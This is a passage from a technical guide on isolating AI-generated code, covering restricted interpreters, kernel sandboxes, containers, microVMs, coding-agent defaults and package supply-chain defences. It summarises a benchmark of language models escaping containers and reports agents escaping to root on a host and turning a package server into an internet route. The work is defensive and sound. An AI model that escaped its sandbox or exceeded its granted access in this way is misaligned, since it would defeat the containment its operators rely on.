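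Grist, a spreadsheet program, could run formulas in Pyodide on Node.js. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026) records that this setup did not effectively isolate formulas from the server, so a malicious document could run programs there. Grist 1.7.9 fixed this by running Pyodide on Deno, a JavaScript runtime that blocks file and network access unless the user permits it.

The workflow tool n8n had a similar weakness. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68668*, a user who could edit workflows could get past the Pyodide sandbox and run commands with n8n's own permissions. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* describes the repair, which runs ordinary Python in a separate task runner and replaced Pyodide as the default in version 2.0.0. Grist's repair uses different software, but neither repair depends on filtering Python more carefully.

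### Start-up time and missing libraries

Restricting the language is attractive for automated search because a small interpreter starts quickly. *Monty* reports Pydantic's own measurements of the time needed to get a new sandbox and add 1 + 1. The last column of the table multiplies each time by 10,000 to give the total for a search that tests 10,000 programs one after another.

| Sandbox | One start | 10,000 starts |
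|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.80 ms | 8 seconds |
| WebAssembly with WASI | 16 ms | 2.7 minutes |
| Local Docker container | 195 ms | 33 minutes |
| Remote sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 4.2 hours |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 7.5 hours |

The comparison favours Monty because it takes a worker process from a pool that is already running, while the others start from nothing. However, a compromised worker could read data from later sessions if it is reused. By default, Monty replaces a worker after 1,000 sessions, but Pydantic recommends replacing it after every session when users do not trust each other. Start-up time matters much less for slow simulations. If each run takes a minute, starting a Docker container adds only about 0.3% to the time.

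Missing libraries are a bigger obstacle. Monty cannot call compiled code, and Pydantic expects that Monty will probably never support third-party packages, so generated code cannot import NumPy or MuJoCo. WebAssembly can run compiled libraries, but only after somebody has built them for it, and a simulator that depends on a graphics card or several cooperating programs may be hard to convert. Monty also lacks some ordinary Python features. Willison (2026) found in *pydantic-monty investigation* that unsupported features generally cause clear errors, which a harness can send back to the generator so that it can fix the code.

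An engineer can often keep the library outside the restricted language. The harness again runs MuJoCo separately from the generated program, which calls it through a single function. That function must check that the starting height is a number within a sensible range. This works well when the existing engine does the physics, but it does not help a generator that needs to write a new contact model with fast numerical libraries.

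### When the language is enough

A restricted language can be enough on its own to contain code at level 1 or 2 if the interpreter is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which is Anderson's third requirement. The language with three operations for the falling block meets this requirement because an engineer can read the whole interpreter, test every operation and limit the number of steps. The interpreter must also handle no secrets, and every function it offers must be safe for any argument the generator chooses.

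Monty is harder to check because it implements much more of Python. Its separate worker process is a reasonable barrier against mistakes, but if an attacker can influence the generator, the worker should also run inside an operating-system sandbox. Pydantic offers this isolation in its commercial version. An engineer can also combine two language-level barriers, as Willison did in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*.

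From level 3 upwards, language restriction can only be a first layer, because the generator needs full Python or compiled libraries, and compiled code does not pass through the interpreter's checks. A filter is still useful for catching mistakes early. Hermetic is a tool that restricts Python programs from within. Its *Threat Model* describes it as sufficient against accidental side effects, but for untrusted code recommends running it inside an operating-system sandbox, which serves as the actual security boundary.

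## Isolating generated code from the host machine

At level 3 and above, the operating system or a virtual machine has to contain the generated code. Several mechanisms can do this, and they differ mainly in how much software has to be free of flaws for the isolation to work.

### System calls

An ordinary program can calculate and use its own memory, but it cannot reach a disk or a network directly. It has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. The falling-block simulator makes system calls when it loads Python, reserves memory and prints its two results. It makes almost no system calls while computing the 505 steps in between.

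To steal the harness's key, the simulator must request the key's file through a system call. The kernel then checks whether the account running the simulator has permission to read the file. On a developer's laptop, the harness and the simulator often run under the same account, so the kernel opens the file.

The kernel handles every such request, which meets Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check each access. But Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than anyone can verify. A program that exploits a flaw in that code through a permitted system call may take over the kernel and gain control of every check it makes.

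### Restricting a single process

Sandboxes on Linux usually combine several kernel features, including namespaces, which give a process its own view of files, processes or network connections. If that view leaves out a directory that holds a key, the process can't open the key by its path. Bubblewrap, a small program that Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, builds such a view for one command without administrator rights.

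Bubblewrap relies on user namespaces, which let an ordinary account act as root inside the namespace. A program with that role can also reach parts of the kernel that ordinary accounts cannot. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in one of these parts, the network packet filter nf_tables, where a single stray character had inverted a check. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict user namespaces by default, so an administrator has to make an exception for bubblewrap, as Anthropic explains in its instructions for Claude Code. The exception allows the sandbox to run but exposes more of the kernel.

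Seccomp filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. For example, it can refuse every call that opens a network connection. It cannot filter by file name, because the program passes only the memory address where the name is stored. A strict filter exposes less of the kernel to attack, but code can still exploit a flaw in any permitted call.

Landlock restricts access to files and network ports. A process gives up access to everything except the directories it lists, and neither it nor any program it starts can regain that access. Files that the process opened beforehand stay open, so a harness that leaves its key file open can still expose the key to generated code. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a later version that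 uses bubblewrap and seccomp.

On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile to a process and everything it starts. The profile contains rules about files, network connections and messages to other applications. One permissive rule can let code get around the others. For example, Claude Code has a setting that allows Apple Events, the messages Mac programs use to control each other, and Anthropic warns that when it is on, sandboxed commands can launch other applications outside the sandbox.

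These mechanisms add little overhead, because the kernel already handles the calls and starting a sandbox takes little more work than starting a process. However, one flaw in the host's kernel can defeat all of them at once.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container combines Linux isolation features with an image, which supplies its files. A runtime program, most often runc, creates the namespaces, loads a seccomp filter, removes most of root's powers and limits memory and processes. The code inside still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in either the kernel or runc can let it out. Rashidi describes a runc flaw from 2024, since patched, in which runc left open a reference to a host directory that a crafted container could follow to the host's files.

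gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It is an ordinary program, written in Go, that handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. Code that exploits a flaw in gVisor gains control of a restricted process and normally needs another flaw to reach the host.

The additional kernel slows programs down. Young and colleagues reported in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019) that system calls were 2.2 times slower under gVisor and opening files 216 times slower. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling. The falling block simulation would run at almost the same speed, but a simulator that loads thousands of mesh files could slow down noticeably.

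A microVM has its own kernel and is confined by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, using features of the processor. A program that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Firecracker, which Amazon built for short cloud jobs, emulates only a few simple devices, so a guest has little code to attack. Its developers reported in 2020 that a Firecracker microVM reaches application code in less than 125 ms and needs less than 5 MB of additional memory. Pydantic measured 195 ms for a Docker container, but it used a different machine and method, so the two times are not directly comparable. Even so, speed alone is no longer a strong reason to prefer containers.

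An agent in a microVM may still have a path to the host, because the hypervisor can have flaws and most users want to share at least one folder with the agent. Docker now runs coding agents in microVMs, but its advertised "no path back to the host" is too strong a claim. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026) reports an attack called SharedRoot, in which researchers shared one folder on a Mac with an agent inside a Linux virtual machine. They combined a kernel bug with four design gaps to get the agent to read and write files well outside that folder. The program that serves a shared folder therefore has to run on the host and reject every path outside the folder, whatever the guest's kernel requests.

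| Barrier | What it controls | What can defeat it alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files, processes and networks the code can find | A kernel flaw; one shared socket or directory too many | Little more than starting a process |
| Seccomp | Which system calls the code can make | A flaw in a permitted call | A short check at each call |
| Landlock | Which files and ports the code can open | A kernel flaw; a file opened beforehand | A short check at each access |
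| Seatbelt | Files, networks and messages on macOS | A kernel flaw; a rule that lets code start other applications | A short check at each access |
| Container | All of the Linux items, plus memory and process limits | A flaw in the kernel or runtime; a configuration error | 195 ms to start |
| gVisor | Every system call, in a separate kernel | An unsafe shared directory or socket; a flaw in gVisor usually needs another in the host | System calls 2.2 times slower in 2019 |
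| MicroVM | The guest's access to memory and virtual devices | A hypervisor flaw; an unsafe shared folder | Under 125 ms to start in 2020 |

### Setting up the sandbox

The following steps use Docker's options, but other container software has equivalents.

1. Run the code as an unprivileged user. Docker starts programs as root inside the container unless the image or the `--user` option sets another account. `--cap-drop ALL` removes the separate powers that Linux grants to root, and the `no-new-privileges` setting keeps a program from regaining them.
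2. Make the image read-only with `--read-only`. Generated code then can't change the Python interpreter or MuJoCo on disk, although it can still replace functions in its own memory.
3. Provide one writable directory with a size limit. For the falling block, 64 MB of temporary storage in memory is ample, and it disappears when the container stops. The harness should also limit printed output. By default, Docker saves this output in a log file on the host with no maximum size, so a simulator that prints a line at every step can fill the host's disk without permission to write there.
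4. Share nothing else with the container, and disable its network with `--network none`. The most dangerous thing to share is the Docker socket, a local connection for giving commands to Docker. Any program that can use it can tell Docker to start another container with full access to the host's files.
5. Leave out all credentials. The harness can call the generator from outside, so the simulator needs no key. Where a key is needed to prepare the environment, it can disappear before generated code starts. OpenAI does this in the hosted version of Codex, which provides secrets during setup and removes them before the agent begins.
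6. Limit memory, processes and time. `--memory` and `--pids-limit` cover the first two. Docker has no option that stops a container after a set time, so the harness has to watch the clock and stop the container itself. A limit on processor time alone would miss a program that sleeps forever, because sleeping uses none.

The steps still matter inside a microVM. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) summarises guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which generally considers ordinary containers too weak to form a strong boundary on their own. The Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary network access and privileges.

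### How well language models escape from containers

Marchand and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well language models can break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks gives the model a container with a known weakness that the researchers added on purpose. The weaknesses lie at three layers.

- Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. In one, an account has permission to create new containers with access to the host.
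- Eight concern the container engine and runtime. They include an exposed Docker socket, unnecessary root powers and old flaws in runc.
- Six concern the host's kernel. Most use flaws that Linux developers repaired years ago, and one lets the container access the host's processes.

Each container ran inside a virtual machine, which kept the model isolated from the computer running the test even if it escaped the container. To succeed, the model had to read a short text from a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. It had a shell, network access and, in most tasks, root privileges inside the container. Its instructions were to escape, but they did not identify the weakness it would find. Only the exact text counted as success, so claiming to have escaped was not enough.

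Each model attempted each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others checked the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take a professional less than half an hour, while the kernel flaws at level 5 would take one to two hours.

GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both did well on the easy configuration errors, but each succeeded in only 40% of runs at difficulty 3 and in none at difficulties 4 and 5. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded in 18% and 16% of their runs.

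The zero success rates at difficulties 4 and 5 offer limited reassurance, because each model made only 25 attempts across the five tasks at those levels. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 25 about 7% of the time. Many runs cost around a dollar, and success rates rose steadily with the number of tokens, so someone running an automated search could afford far more attempts than the researchers made.

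A model may also score low because it is unwilling to do the task. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its runs, fewer than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training might have weakened GPT-5.2's skills. But the model also stopped before using up its tokens in 92.3% of its failed runs, often using the language of refusal, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

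In another test, the researchers told the models which weakness was present. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 once it had used more than 100,000 tokens. Keeping the configuration secret may therefore slow an escape by some models, but it is a poor substitute for fixing the weakness.

The models also found four escapes that the researchers had not planned. Two relied on the virtual machine software's publicly known default password or key, and the other two on a different flaw in the same old kernel. The researchers replaced the credentials and removed the kernel feature or privilege that made each escape possible. An engineer who closes only the expected route can miss others, as the researchers did.

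The revised version of the paper adds results for four newer models, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks in the public benchmark at least once. By the same measure, Opus 4.5 solved ten (56%). Part of the gain may come from the token limit, which was 40 times higher, so the results do not show how much the models themselves improved.

Some runs failed because the models broke their own sandbox while attacking it.

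| Model | Failed runs | Of these, sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and end the agent's access in a real deployment. This assumes that somebody notices the crash, but in a search that runs thousands of programs, a harness that silently starts a new sandbox after each crash would give the generator another attempt.

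The benchmark tests known weaknesses in unmonitored containers, and its models are told to escape. It does not measure whether a model could break out of a patched and carefully configured container, or how often a model asked to simulate a falling block would try. However, its agents were simple and had no web search or long-term memory, so better tools might raise the scores. The results justify the paper's advice to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

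### Kernel and hypervisor flaws disclosed in 2026

Known vulnerabilities are a realistic threat if new ones appear faster than operators install patches. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine entries from May to July 2026. All nine have patches and public exploit code, and attackers have used two of them.

Copy Fail is a flaw in the kernel's interface for encryption. It gave attackers a way out of cloud containers, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. Within two weeks, a researcher published a working exploit for a second flaw, after the collapse of an agreement to keep that flaw secret until developers had prepared for it. Settings inside a container can't repair such flaws, so the operator has to update the host's kernel or, where possible, disable the affected part.

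AI agents have already used a kernel flaw of this kind to escape from a container. Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* summarises the episode, which comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, agents found a publicly disclosed kernel flaw, adapted an exploit for it, escaped from a container that ran a package server and obtained root on the underlying machine. Linux distributions fix the flaw through kernel updates. Because the agents were working on a cybersecurity task, this too is weak evidence about a generator with an ordinary simulation task, but they attacked part of OpenAI's working infrastructure rather than a benchmark container.

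MicroVMs avoid most of these problems because an attack by the generated code reaches the guest kernel first. Their isolation depends on the hypervisor instead. The UW–Madison list includes Januscape, a flaw that allows an escape from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Firecracker uses KVM, so operators of Firecracker microVMs also have to keep the host's kernel up to date.

Commercial sandboxes can be slow to adopt security fixes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares products based on containers, gVisor-style kernels and microVMs. When researchers and developers coordinated the disclosure of a vulnerability, the underlying software had a fix the same day, but products that include this software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a fix. Some suppliers did not reveal their version policy. An engineer should therefore ask a supplier which version its product runs and how quickly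 it updates, as well as whether it uses microVMs.

If nobody has tested a product in public, the absence of reported flaws is weak evidence that it is safe. *AI Code Sandboxes* found no product that combined a microVM with continuous public fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs.

### Default sandboxes of coding agents

An engineer can build a pipeline around an existing coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run shell commands. The three best-known command-line agents have different default protections.

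| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On | User has to enable it |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Working directory and a temporary directory | Workspace and temporary directories | Project directory |
| Network for sandboxed commands | No domains until somebody approves them | Off | Open in the default macOS profile |
| Main mechanisms | Seatbelt; bubblewrap | Seatbelt; bubblewrap and seccomp | Seatbelt; Docker or Podman; optionally gVisor |

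Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but its file tools and several helper programs run outside it. Anthropic states that sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer by default, including credential files. A harness should therefore block access to those files or run the agent on a machine without them. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar sandbox to cover everything in a session.

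By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if a required package such as bubblewrap is missing. It can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and it needs no approval to do so in the mode that skips permission prompts. Both defaults suit a developer who wants to keep working, but they are dangerous in an unattended search. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true prevents the first behavior, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents the second.

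Codex has the strictest defaults of the three. Its sandbox also protects some directories inside the workspace, such as the one that holds the agent's configuration, because other programs might act on files that sandboxed code has changed. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that can deny access to chosen files, such as those with secret settings.

Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* calls gVisor the strongest isolation available for its agent, but a user has to select it by name. The default profile on macOS limits file writes but leaves the network open, so a simulator that reads a key can also send it over the network. Gemini CLI also has a sandbox for individual operations, which asks the user for more permissions when a command needs them.

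All three agents are harder to isolate inside a Docker container. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for containers, which Anthropic advises using only when something else provides the isolation. OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's own sandbox and relying on the container, but warns that a malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. Google's instructions require the user to share the host's Docker socket, so the agent runs in a container from which it can control the host. SandboxEscapeBench rates an escape through that socket at difficulty 1, with an expected time of less than ten minutes. Running the agent in a virtual machine avoids sharing the host's socket. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends such isolated machines for agent workloads, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

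Coding agents can have flaws outside their sandboxes. Rashidi lists two in Claude Code, both since repaired, that let a malicious project run code or leak keys before the user had agreed to trust the project. Participants in the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, under rules that required an attack through ordinary use and excluded unsafe modes. A harness that opens projects from the internet therefore needs a barrier around the whole agent, however well the agent confines its commands.

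### Simulators that need a graphics card

Some simulators compute thousands of scenes at once on a graphics card (GPU). A program controls the card by sending commands to a driver, which normally runs in the host's kernel. The program sends these commands in blocks of data that seccomp cannot inspect. Giving a container access to the card therefore exposes a lot of additional kernel code to whatever the generator writes.

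gVisor helps less here than with ordinary programs, because it has to pass many of the commands on to the host's driver. A virtual machine can offer a clearer separation if the operator assigns it an entire card. The driver then runs in the guest's kernel, and a flaw in it does not immediately endanger the host. This is expensive when many small runs need a GPU, and the operator has to reset the card between runs so that no data remain in its memory.

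The software that connects a GPU to a container can also break the container's isolation. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes this connection with root privileges on the host while the container starts. It had a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in which something could change between a safety check and the action that depended on it. A specially crafted image could exploit that gap to reach the host's files. NVIDIA's fix in version 1.16.2 was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 fixed the remaining flaw, which is tracked as CVE-2025-23359.

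The attack required a crafted image. A pipeline was therefore much less exposed if the engineer built the image and the generator only ran code inside it than if the generator could write the image's build instructions. In this case, letting the generator build an image to install software also gave it influence over a program with root privileges on the host.

Many pipelines can keep generated code away from the GPU. If a trusted engine already runs separately from the generated program, only the engine's container needs GPU access. If the generator has to write GPU code, a virtual machine with its own GPU is safer. Docker's memory limit does not cover GPU memory, so the harness should run one job per GPU and stop each job after a time limit.

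## Installing packages

A generator at level 4 can install packages, which brings third-party code into the sandbox with the same permissions as the generated program. That code can use any network connection the installation needed. The engineer therefore has to control which packages enter the sandbox and when their code first runs.

### Where a package's code runs

Most packages come from public registries, servers where almost anyone can publish software. The largest are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If the generator runs `pip install mujoco` to get the Python version of MuJoCo, the request leads to five steps.

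1. The installer looks up the name and, if the command does not fix a version, normally picks the newest suitable release. No package code runs yet, but whoever owns the name decides what the installer will fetch.
2. The installer works out the dependencies. MuJoCo needs NumPy and several other packages, and some of these need further packages. If a Python package exists only as source code, pip may have to run its build program just to learn what it needs, so a stranger's code can run at this step.
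3. The installer downloads the files. This runs no package code.
4. The installer builds and installs the packages. A source package runs its build program, and npm runs any installation scripts that a package declares. For a prebuilt Python package, called a wheel, pip only unpacks and copies files.
5. The generated program imports the package, and Python runs the package's opening code and that of every dependency it imports.

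During installation, package code runs with the permissions of the account that started the installer. In many containers that account is root, so a dependency the model never named can change the Python interpreter. When the generated program later imports the package, the package code runs with that program's permissions.

Attackers have used several of these openings. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes altered Mistral AI packages that ran a script before installation. In the same campaign, packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, listed an extra dependency on GitHub with its own script, so part of the attack came from outside the registry. The Hacker News' *Compromised dYdX npm and PyPI Packages Deliver Wallet Stealers and RAT Malware* (2026) describes a malicious Python release whose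 remote-control program started on import, so it needed no installation script.

Package code can also run without an import. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a common interface to many language models. PyPI describes the malware as running on install, but HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports more specifically that both releases ran it when a program imported one of LiteLLM's modules. Version 1.82.8 also contained a configuration file that made every Python process in the environment run the malware at start-up. With that version installed, a harness that tested the falling block from the same environment would have run the malware too, even if neither the harness nor the simulator used LiteLLM.

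### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register these names and wait for someone to install the packages, a practice security researchers call slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues published the best-known measurement of how often models invent package names in 2025. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, in answer to questions that came partly from Stack Overflow and partly from a language model. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), invented names made up an average of 5.2% of package references for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names.

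Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. He checked the package names against the live registries and counted a name as invented only if it did not exist when the model produced it. Invented names made up between 3.6% of package references (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model in the older study also reached 3.6%, so the leading models have hardly improved. However, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 is now level with the commercial models. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. At those rates, a search that generates 10,000 programs would produce roughly 220 to 340 with such a name.

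Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's results, someone registered only 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. But an attacker can choose names that several models invent. All five models had 104 invented names in common, and Churilov estimates that collecting such a list costs about $1,160 in model fees.

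His models answered without searching a registry. An agent might search one, so its rate could be lower. It could also be higher than he measured, because the old questions may have been in the models' training data. Small models are much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of their Python package names. Letting them retrieve relevant information before answering reduced this to 11.5%, which is still high for an automated search.

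These rates leave out invented names that come from the question itself. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes these from names that a model invents unprompted. Questions containing invented names fool even good models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for help with an npm package that did not exist, and 16 answered as if it did. One supplied an installation command, examples and a security tip. The model with the lowest overall rate attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. A web page that mentions a made-up package could mislead a generator in the same way.

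A harness can create the problem by itself if it responds to a missing module by installing a package of the same name. Programs import the image library OpenCV as `cv2`, for example, but the package is called `opencv-python`. Installing a package under the module's name would fetch whatever a stranger had registered under that name. Churilov removed 26 entries from an earlier list of shared names because the code was correct and only the module's name differed from the package's.

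Checking that a package exists is not enough to make it safe to install. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes a check of this kind while the model is still writing the name, which prevents failed installations. But an unregistered name is harmless until an attacker registers it, and from then on it passes any check against the current registry. A list of approved packages doesn't have this weakness.

### Compromised releases of real packages

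Installing a package by its correct name can also bring in malicious code. An attacker who steals a maintainer's credentials can add malware to a widely used package, and that malware can steal more credentials from people who install it. In 2025, a worm that spread through stolen credentials compromised over 500 npm packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

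The LiteLLM attack is especially relevant because a harness might well use LiteLLM to call its generator. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further installations. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the registry and published a timeline, so its figure is probably more reliable. Between upload and quarantine, the malicious releases had over 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installations a minute, and PyPI concludes that 40–50% of them took the latest version.

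A week later, attackers published malicious releases of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. They had invited its lead maintainer to a fake online meeting and persuaded him to install malware on his computer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's timeline, according to which the first malicious release appeared at 00:21 UTC and npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15. Outsiders noticed the attack after about 40 minutes, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete their reports.

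A valid signature does not guarantee that a package is safe. In the TanStack attack, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a release was built. The records were accurate because the attackers had hijacked the project's own release process.

### Controls, from safest to loosest

The safest choice is a prebuilt image, which keeps the generator at level 3. The generator can still invent a package name, but the import then fails without contacting a registry. The image has to pin its package versions. An image built with the latest LiteLLM at a random time on the day of the attack would have had about an 11% chance of including the malicious release, and it would have remained infected after PyPI removed that release. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, reports that LiteLLM's own Docker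 image pins its dependencies and that, according to the company, users of that image were not affected.

The next option is to separate installation from the run. Codex cloud, the hosted version of Codex, works this way. A set-up script installs packages with full internet access. OpenAI says the agent then works without the set-up secrets and, by default, offline. If the agent later invents a package name, it cannot download a package by that name unless someone has enabled internet access.

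This separation protects the secrets from the agent but not from the packages, because malicious code that runs during set-up can read the secrets and send them over the network. The code may also stay in the environment, because Codex caches prepared containers. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that business customers share this cache with everyone who can use the environment. If the set-up script has installed a malicious release, removing that release from the registry does not remove it from the cached container.

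An engineer who controls the whole pipeline can avoid this by splitting set-up into two steps. The harness first downloads prebuilt packages without installing them, then turns off the network and installs from the downloaded files, so no package code runs while the sandbox is online. Set-up should contain no secrets. If a private registry requires a password, a proxy outside the sandbox can add it to requests. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* describes a similar arrangement, in which a session can use network secrets but cannot read them.

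A lockfile restricts the installer to a fixed list of packages, including indirect dependencies. It records each package's version and a hash, a short value computed from the package file's contents. The installer computes the hash of each download and stops if it differs from the recorded one. PyPI points out that the common command `pip freeze` records versions but no hashes, so its output is not a lockfile in this sense.

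Lockfiles prevent a reviewed script from installing a malicious package version published after the review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script named a package without fixing its version. The attacker could later publish a malicious version, which the unchanged script would install on its next run. A reviewer would have found nothing, because the malicious code did not exist yet. However, a lockfile gives no protection if the recorded file was malicious from the start. The generator also must not be able to edit the lockfile, since it could add a package name it invented and the hash of a file an attacker published under that name.

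The installer can also refuse to run package code. For Python, this means accepting only wheels. For npm, it means disabling installation scripts, as CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommends. Both settings stop malware that depends on a build program or script, but neither would have stopped the malware in LiteLLM, because the evidence in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*, the official advisory, includes a malicious file in a wheel. The settings are most useful when installing and running are separate phases, because malware then can't run until the network is off.

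A waiting period, also called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, which gives others time to find any malware in them. Renovate, a tool that updates dependencies, introduced such a setting in 2019 because npm allowed authors to withdraw packages within 72 hours of publishing them. Many other tools, including npm and uv, added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026 to slow the spread of malicious releases, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026).

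The loosest arrangement lets the generator install packages during a run through a curated mirror, an internal server that offers only approved packages and versions. The mirror blocks invented package names and unreviewed releases. If the sandbox can reach nothing else, it also can't fetch dependencies from GitHub like the one in the TanStack attack. How well this control works depends on who approves the packages. A mirror that automatically copies every new release from PyPI would also have served the malicious LiteLLM release. The server itself needs strict limits too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents turned an internal package server into a route to the internet.

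### Three requests for a physics package

Suppose the generator has to simulate the tumbling block with air resistance and has no packages yet. It requests MuJoCo by its correct name, along with an air-resistance add-on that it has invented. An attacker registered the add-on's name a month ago. Another attacker has taken over one of MuJoCo's dependencies and published a malicious release three hours ago. The table shows what each control does on its own.

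| Control | MuJoCo | Invented add-on | Malicious dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebuilt image | Works if the engineer included it | Import fails | Absent, unless the image is less than three hours old |
| Online set-up, offline run | Installs during set-up | Fails during the run; installs if the set-up script names it | Installs during set-up and may run with network access |
| Lockfile with hashes | Installs the recorded files | Fails, because the lockfile does not list it | Stays out, unless someone updated the lockfile in the last three hours |
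| Wheels only | Installs | Installs if the attacker supplied a wheel; code runs later | Installs if the attacker supplied a wheel; code runs later |
| Seven-day waiting period | Installs a release at least a week old | Installs, because the package is a month old | Stays out; the installer takes an older release |
| Curated mirror | Installs the approved version | Fails | Stays out until someone approves it |

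Disabling npm's installation scripts has no row because this example uses Python, but its effect would be similar to that of accepting only wheels.

An engineer who wants to allow installation can combine the controls. The harness takes MuJoCo and its dependencies from the mirror, checks their hashes against the lockfile, disconnects the network and installs the wheels. The request for the add-on fails with a message saying the package is not available. The generator loses little, because it can write a simple formula for air resistance itself. The malicious dependency is not installed, because the lockfile lists an older release. If a reviewer approved it by mistake, its code would run without network access or secrets, so it could only falsify the result or attack the sandbox.

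If an installation fails, the harness should not try similar names. More than half of the 104 names that all of Churilov's models invented differ from a real package by one character. Such names also attract attackers who hope for typing errors, so each further guess adds risk.

### How well a waiting period works

A waiting period stops a malicious release if the registry removes it before the period ends. Even a short wait would have stopped the attacks of March 2026.

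| Package | Time until removal or quarantine | Would a one-day wait have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| axios | 2 hours 54 minutes | Yes |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |

The campaign that hit LiteLLM also targeted the telnyx library, and PyPI gives the time for that case too. A four-hour wait would have been enough in all three cases, but would leave little margin for a slower response.

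A larger test gave a similar result to the three famous cases, which could be misleading on their own. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) examined 41 malicious releases and found that a one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. A seven-day wait, the period CISA recommends for npm, would have kept out 40.

The same study tested a rule in pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. The rule caught only 17 of the 41, but these included all five that the one-day wait missed, so it is a useful addition to the wait. However, it caught none of eight malicious versions from two further incidents in which attackers apparently used stolen credentials.

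Waiting before installing a package helps much less when nobody notices the malware. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious npm packages, the first of which appeared in August 2023. A seven-day wait would have given little protection against a campaign that lasted three years. Waiting is also a weak defence against package names that the model invents, because an attacker can register one and leave it alone until the package is old enough to be installed.

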